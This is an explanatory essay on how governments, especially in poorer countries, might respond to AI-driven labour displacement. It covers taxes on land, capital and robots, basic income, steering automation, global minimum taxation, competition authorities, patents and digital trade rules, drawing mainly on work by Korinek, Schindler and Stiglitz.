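Korinek and colleagues would shift taxes to land, monopoly profits and pollution. Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing pollution reduces harm as well as raising money. They would also tax capital more. The usual objection is that investors then build less, so workers end up paying through lower wages. Korinek and colleagues reply that public investment in schools and infrastructure can more than make up for this.

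The countries that most need the money have the least to tax. They have landowners and local monopolies to tax, but their large informal sectors pay little. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz suggest ending harmful subsidies and exemptions, and using digital platforms as a source of tax records. For example, cash taxi fares are hard to trace, but a ride-hailing app records the fares and most of the tips.

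Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out who would have to pay for compensation. In their model, AI lowers the wages of the workers it can replace and raises those of the engineers and researchers who build it. Total output grows, so a tax on the engineers can keep the other workers at their old standard of living. If one company has a monopoly on AI, taxing its profits does not raise enough at first but eventually does. But the model covers a single economy, so it does not solve the problem of winners and losers in different countries.

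Korinek and colleagues favor public spending on projects that employ many unskilled workers and also benefit poorer people, such as roads and public transport in poor districts, health care, and care for the elderly. Such projects raise wages before any redistribution takes place. The paper also calls for spending on internet access, which poorer countries could provide through wireless networks to avoid the cost of laying cables. It considers education necessary but "far from a panacea", because education can widen the gaps between people of different ability and cannot stop labor's overall share of income from falling.

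World Bank president Ajay Banga expects 1.2 billion young people in developing countries to reach working age over the next decade, while those countries create 420 million jobs, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). But at the same meetings Georgieva urged finance ministers to cut deficits and rebuild their reserves, and Banga said that public money alone could not close the gap. A government would find it hard to follow that advice and also run a public works program.

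### Basic income and robot taxes

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Since AI may create losers worldwide, Korinek and colleagues think the best version would cover everyone in the world equally. But they dismiss this as "still in the realm of fantasy", because governments do not make the large transfers between countries that it would require. Existing schemes depend on where a person happens to be born. Alaska, for instance, pays its residents a dividend from oil revenue.

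For the near future, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz would rather create jobs, for example in clean energy and care. They also propose that firms give shares to a national fund when they receive government aid or build on publicly funded research. Every citizen would own part of the fund. It would raise revenue much as a tax on capital does, but without discouraging new investment. They doubt it could support a population in which few people work.

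Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz mention a robot tax only in a footnote. A tax authority would have to decide what separates a robot from any other machine, and the tax might discourage innovation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, make a case for a temporary one. In their model of the United States, the government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still in the labor force, and stop once they retire. Garment workers in poor countries may be just as unable to change occupation, but their governments cannot tax robots used in the United States.

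Korinek later assessed taxes on robots, computing power and tokens (the small units of text that language models process) with Lockwood in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They compared taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting, because a government that takes more now leaves less to grow. The right rate therefore depends on how much people discount the future.

### Why markets may automate too much

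Steering innovation toward technologies that raise the demand for labor is meant to prevent some of the losses that redistribution addresses only after they occur. The well-known theorems about the efficiency of competitive markets take technology as given, and Korinek and colleagues point out that no such theorem covers the choice of what to invent.

An inventor who replaces a worker with a machine counts the saved wage as a gain, regardless of what happens to the worker, who may be in another country. As automation lowers wages, further automation becomes less profitable, which slows it somewhat. This check fails once wages reach subsistence, or if firms keep wages above the market level to motivate their staff.

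Government policy in rich countries can add to the bias. The authors give three examples:

- Very low interest rates made machines cheap to finance. This was a better explanation in 2021 than it is now, since central banks raised rates sharply from 2022.
- Tax systems often favor machines over people. Daron Acemoglu made this case in the IMF's *To reverse widening inequality, keep a tight rein on automation* (2021). US taxes on investment in equipment and software fell from about 15 percent around 2000 to less than 5 percent, by the figures in his IMF article. In July 2025 Congress made it permanent that firms can deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once.
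- Migration limits keep unskilled labor scarce in rich countries and wages there high, so inventors try to save a kind of labor that is plentiful in the world as a whole. The authors concede that more migration could lower wages in the rich countries.

Once a company has paid to develop a machine for high-wage countries, it can sell the machine everywhere. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz give the example of self-checkout kiosks. A supermarket in a poor country may install them even though wages there are too low to have justified inventing them.

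### What steering would cost

Holding back automation reduces output. *Steering Technological Progress*, an unfinished draft by Korinek and Stiglitz from August 2021, models this trade-off with a planner who cannot transfer money between people but can choose what fraction of tasks machines do. That fraction is also the share of income going to the owners of capital, so the more the planner cares about workers, the less she automates.

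The table applies their formula to an economy with equal amounts of capital and labor, where automating half of all tasks gives the highest output.

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 percent | 98.0 | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| 20 percent | 82.5 | 66.0 | 16.5 |

The first step raises workers' income by almost 18 percent and lowers output by 2 percent. The next step raises workers' income by another 7.2 units but lowers output by 15.5 units. A little steering may therefore be worth the lost output if the government has no better way to help workers.

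However, the calculation holds the capital stock fixed. Capital owners lose more than a fifth of their income in the first step, so they would probably invest less, and wages would fall again. Under Caselli and Manning's assumptions, workers would end up worse off than if the planner had left automation alone. The case for steering, like the claim that automation hurts workers, is therefore much stronger in the short run.

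The latest version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, March 2026) gives steering a more limited role. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering helps most where safety nets work badly. Its benefits first increase as technology lowers the value of labor, but past a certain point they decline, and governments should rely more on redistribution. Poorer countries have the weakest safety nets and so the most to gain from steering, but other countries do most of the inventing. If AI advances far enough, poorer countries would also need more redistribution, which they are the least able to afford.

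In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek writes that steering AI can "buy time" to build institutions for an economy that needs little human labor. One possibility is a basic income that starts small and grows automatically as income from sources other than work rises.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

A government that wants to favor labor-using technology has to be able to recognize it. Klinova and Korinek (2021) explain in *AI and Shared Prosperity* that labels such as "augmenting" do not help much. The same software can save labor in one industry and use more of it in another. If software lets each worker produce 10 percent more per hour, a firm that cannot sell more needs about 9 percent fewer workers, but a firm that cuts its price and sells much more as a result may hire.

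Klinova and Korinek suggest that developers ask which workers a system will displace and where they live, who will get the new jobs, and whether lower prices will increase sales. A customer service chatbot displaces workers in the United States, India and the Philippines. The new jobs are probably fewer and in other places, and they go mainly to software engineers and salespeople with degrees. Autonomous grocery delivery looks less harmful because households that used to do their own shopping may start ordering online, which would create work packing orders. Answering these questions can show the direction of an effect, but seldom its size.

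Korinek and Stiglitz concede in the 2021 draft that steering becomes harder the more fundamental an invention is. They reply that people often have a sense of who will gain or lose, that innovators may know when officials do not, and that a government could announce taxes or subsidies in advance and apply them once the effects are clear. The last reply is the most useful because it does not depend on prediction. But a company can use the same language model to assist a call-center worker or to replace her, and a tax on the model would apply to both uses. Governments could more easily influence how firms use such a model than what its developer builds.

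Korinek and colleagues advise poorer countries, which mostly adopt foreign technology, to pick labor-using technologies, adapt them to local conditions and encourage foreign investors who bring them. By contrast, Alvarez, Buera and Trachter (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy*, find that firms have too little incentive to adopt new technology and that governments should subsidize adoption. A government that discourages automation could make its firms fall further behind.

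Steering the adoption of technology also does little for a country's terms of trade. A country can keep its supermarket cashiers by discouraging self-checkout, because supermarkets compete only with others nearby. But if it keeps its garment workers while factories elsewhere automate, it still has to sell its shirts at a world price that automation has lowered.

### Farming and services instead of factories

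Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz do not expect export-led growth through manufacturing to succeed on its own, so they propose a strategy that also covers agriculture and services. Farmers could use algorithms to guide planting and fertilizer use, but someone has to adapt the algorithms to local crops, soil and weather. The authors want governments to do this through extension services, which send experts to advise farmers, as the United States has done since 1914. Online marketplaces could help small farmers get a fair price without middlemen.

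For services, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz mention call centers, labeling images for AI systems, tourism, medical care for foreign patients and homes for retirees from colder countries. They admit that services firms can outsource are often easier to automate. Philippine call centers, which are still growing but with lower targets, are the obvious test of this. Tourism is harder to automate but vulnerable to pandemics.

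Services for local people, such as health care and teaching, are safer and improve lives, but they earn little foreign currency. Low pay is another problem. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, quotes Georgieva as saying that AI's net effect on jobs is positive but the new service jobs "don't pay a lot".

Governments may also back the wrong industries, or the ones with the best lobbyists. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz answer that every country already favors some sectors through its taxes, roads and schools, and that lobbyists can more easily capture a policy that governments don't acknowledge. This is a fair argument for openness, but it does not show that officials will choose well. The strategy also does not suit every country. The shirt exporter with many people and little land cannot replace its lost earnings by farming,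 so it would depend heavily on tourism and other services.

### Taxing multinationals

A multinational can shift profits to a low-tax country through the prices its subsidiaries charge one another, such as fees for using a brand or an algorithm. Korinek and colleagues prefer to add up the company's worldwide profit and divide it among countries by a formula for tax purposes.

The choice of formula can greatly change how much profit a country can tax. Suppose a clothing company has 60 percent of its workers in a poor country but only 5 percent of its sales. That country could tax 5 percent of the company's profit under a formula based only on sales, but 32.5 percent under one that weights sales and workers equally. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage developing countries. Such a formula would be better, however, for a poor country where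 an AI company has customers but no staff.

They also supported a global minimum tax. Governments were already negotiating one at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich economies, endorsed a rate of at least 15 percent on 5 June 2021, six days before the IMF paper came out.

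In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a two-part deal. Pillar One, the part closer to the paper's formula, would let countries tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above 10 percent of revenue, shared in proportion to sales. If a company earned €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion, countries would share the right to tax €5 billion, and a country with 1 percent of the sales could tax €50 million. The treaty for this has never taken effect. The participating countries have now asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

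Pillar Two, the 15 percent minimum tax, is in force in many countries. It applies to companies with revenue above €750 million. If a company pays only 5 percent on its profits in some country, that country can collect the missing 10 points. If it does not, the company's home country can or, failing that, other countries can.

Revenue from the global minimum tax goes first to the places where companies record profits. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Citing the Financial Times, Speck (2026) notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that the tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Some developing countries are taking part. Cakra and Nugroho (2026) describe Indonesia's new rules on registration, filing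 and enforcement in *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax*. But if an AI company sells subscriptions in Jakarta and records the profit in Dublin, the revenue from the minimum tax goes to Ireland.

The United States then won an exemption for groups with US parents. Since January 2026, the agreed rules have spared these groups the charges that one country can impose on profits recorded in another. This removes one way for poorer countries to tax profits that US companies have moved to havens. A country can still top up the tax on profits that US companies record there.

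Many developing countries would rather settle such questions at the United Nations, where each has a vote. Talks on a UN tax convention began in 2025 and should produce a text in 2027, along with a protocol on taxing services sold across borders. Some governments support requiring countries to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match the convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. That could matter for AI because tax treaties usually prevent a country from taxing the business profits of a foreign company that has no office or staff there. But the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the convention cannot change US treaties without US consent.

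### Competition and patents

Countries that are home to technology giants share in the profits those companies earn abroad, so they have little reason to police them. A small country acting alone has little influence over a company worth more than the country's annual output. Korinek and colleagues therefore propose a common competition authority for developing and emerging economies, modeled on how European countries act through the European Union. They also want stricter limits on companies that both run a marketplace and sell in it, and on companies that buy start-ups before they become rivals.

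No authority of that scope exists. The nearest equivalents are regional. The competition commission of COMESA, a bloc of eastern and southern African states, has operated since 2013, and the African Union adopted a competition protocol for its continental free trade area in 2023. The leverage of Europe's regulators would also be hard to match, because few companies can afford to leave a market as rich as the EU. A common authority could still be valuable if it lowered the price of AI, since in Levy Yeyati's model cheaper technology can leave the country that buys it worse off when the supplier has enough bargaining power.

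On patents, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz argue that inventors earn back most of their costs in rich countries and would lose little if poorer countries could use their inventions free of charge sooner. This is less convincing for inventions that only poorer countries need, such as treatments for some tropical diseases, because inventors can't earn back their costs in rich countries. They favor public funding for those inventions.

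World Trade Organization (WTO) rules still require most members to protect patents for 20 years. The least developed countries are exempt until July 2034, under an extension that WTO members agreed to the month the IMF paper appeared. In 2022 members made it easier for developing countries to produce Covid vaccines without the patent holder's consent, but did not agree to do the same for tests and treatments.

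Shorter patents would do little to spread AI. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz acknowledge that companies can keep algorithms secret and keep changing them, so they may not need patents. They want governments to require disclosure of certain key algorithms, at least to check for discrimination.

### Data rules and seats at the table

Trade agreements can hinder such disclosure. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition for selling software, except in specific investigations. Korinek and colleagues criticize the agreement's digital rules for protecting large technology companies and fear that other countries will be unable to change such terms later.

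The United States partly reversed its position in October 2023, when it withdrew support at the WTO for proposals on source code and the free flow of data. In 2024, about 80 WTO members completed a text on electronic commerce that leaves out both subjects. The United States has since renewed its pressure through bilateral deals. In agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Both countries depend on exports to the United States, and they gave up a possible way to tax foreign technology firms in return for better access to the US market.

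Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz also worried that rich countries and China would write the rules for AI without the rest of the world. The situation has since changed somewhat. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance in which every member state can take part. The panel must be geographically balanced, with no more than two members of any one nationality. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members do not represent their governments, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules.
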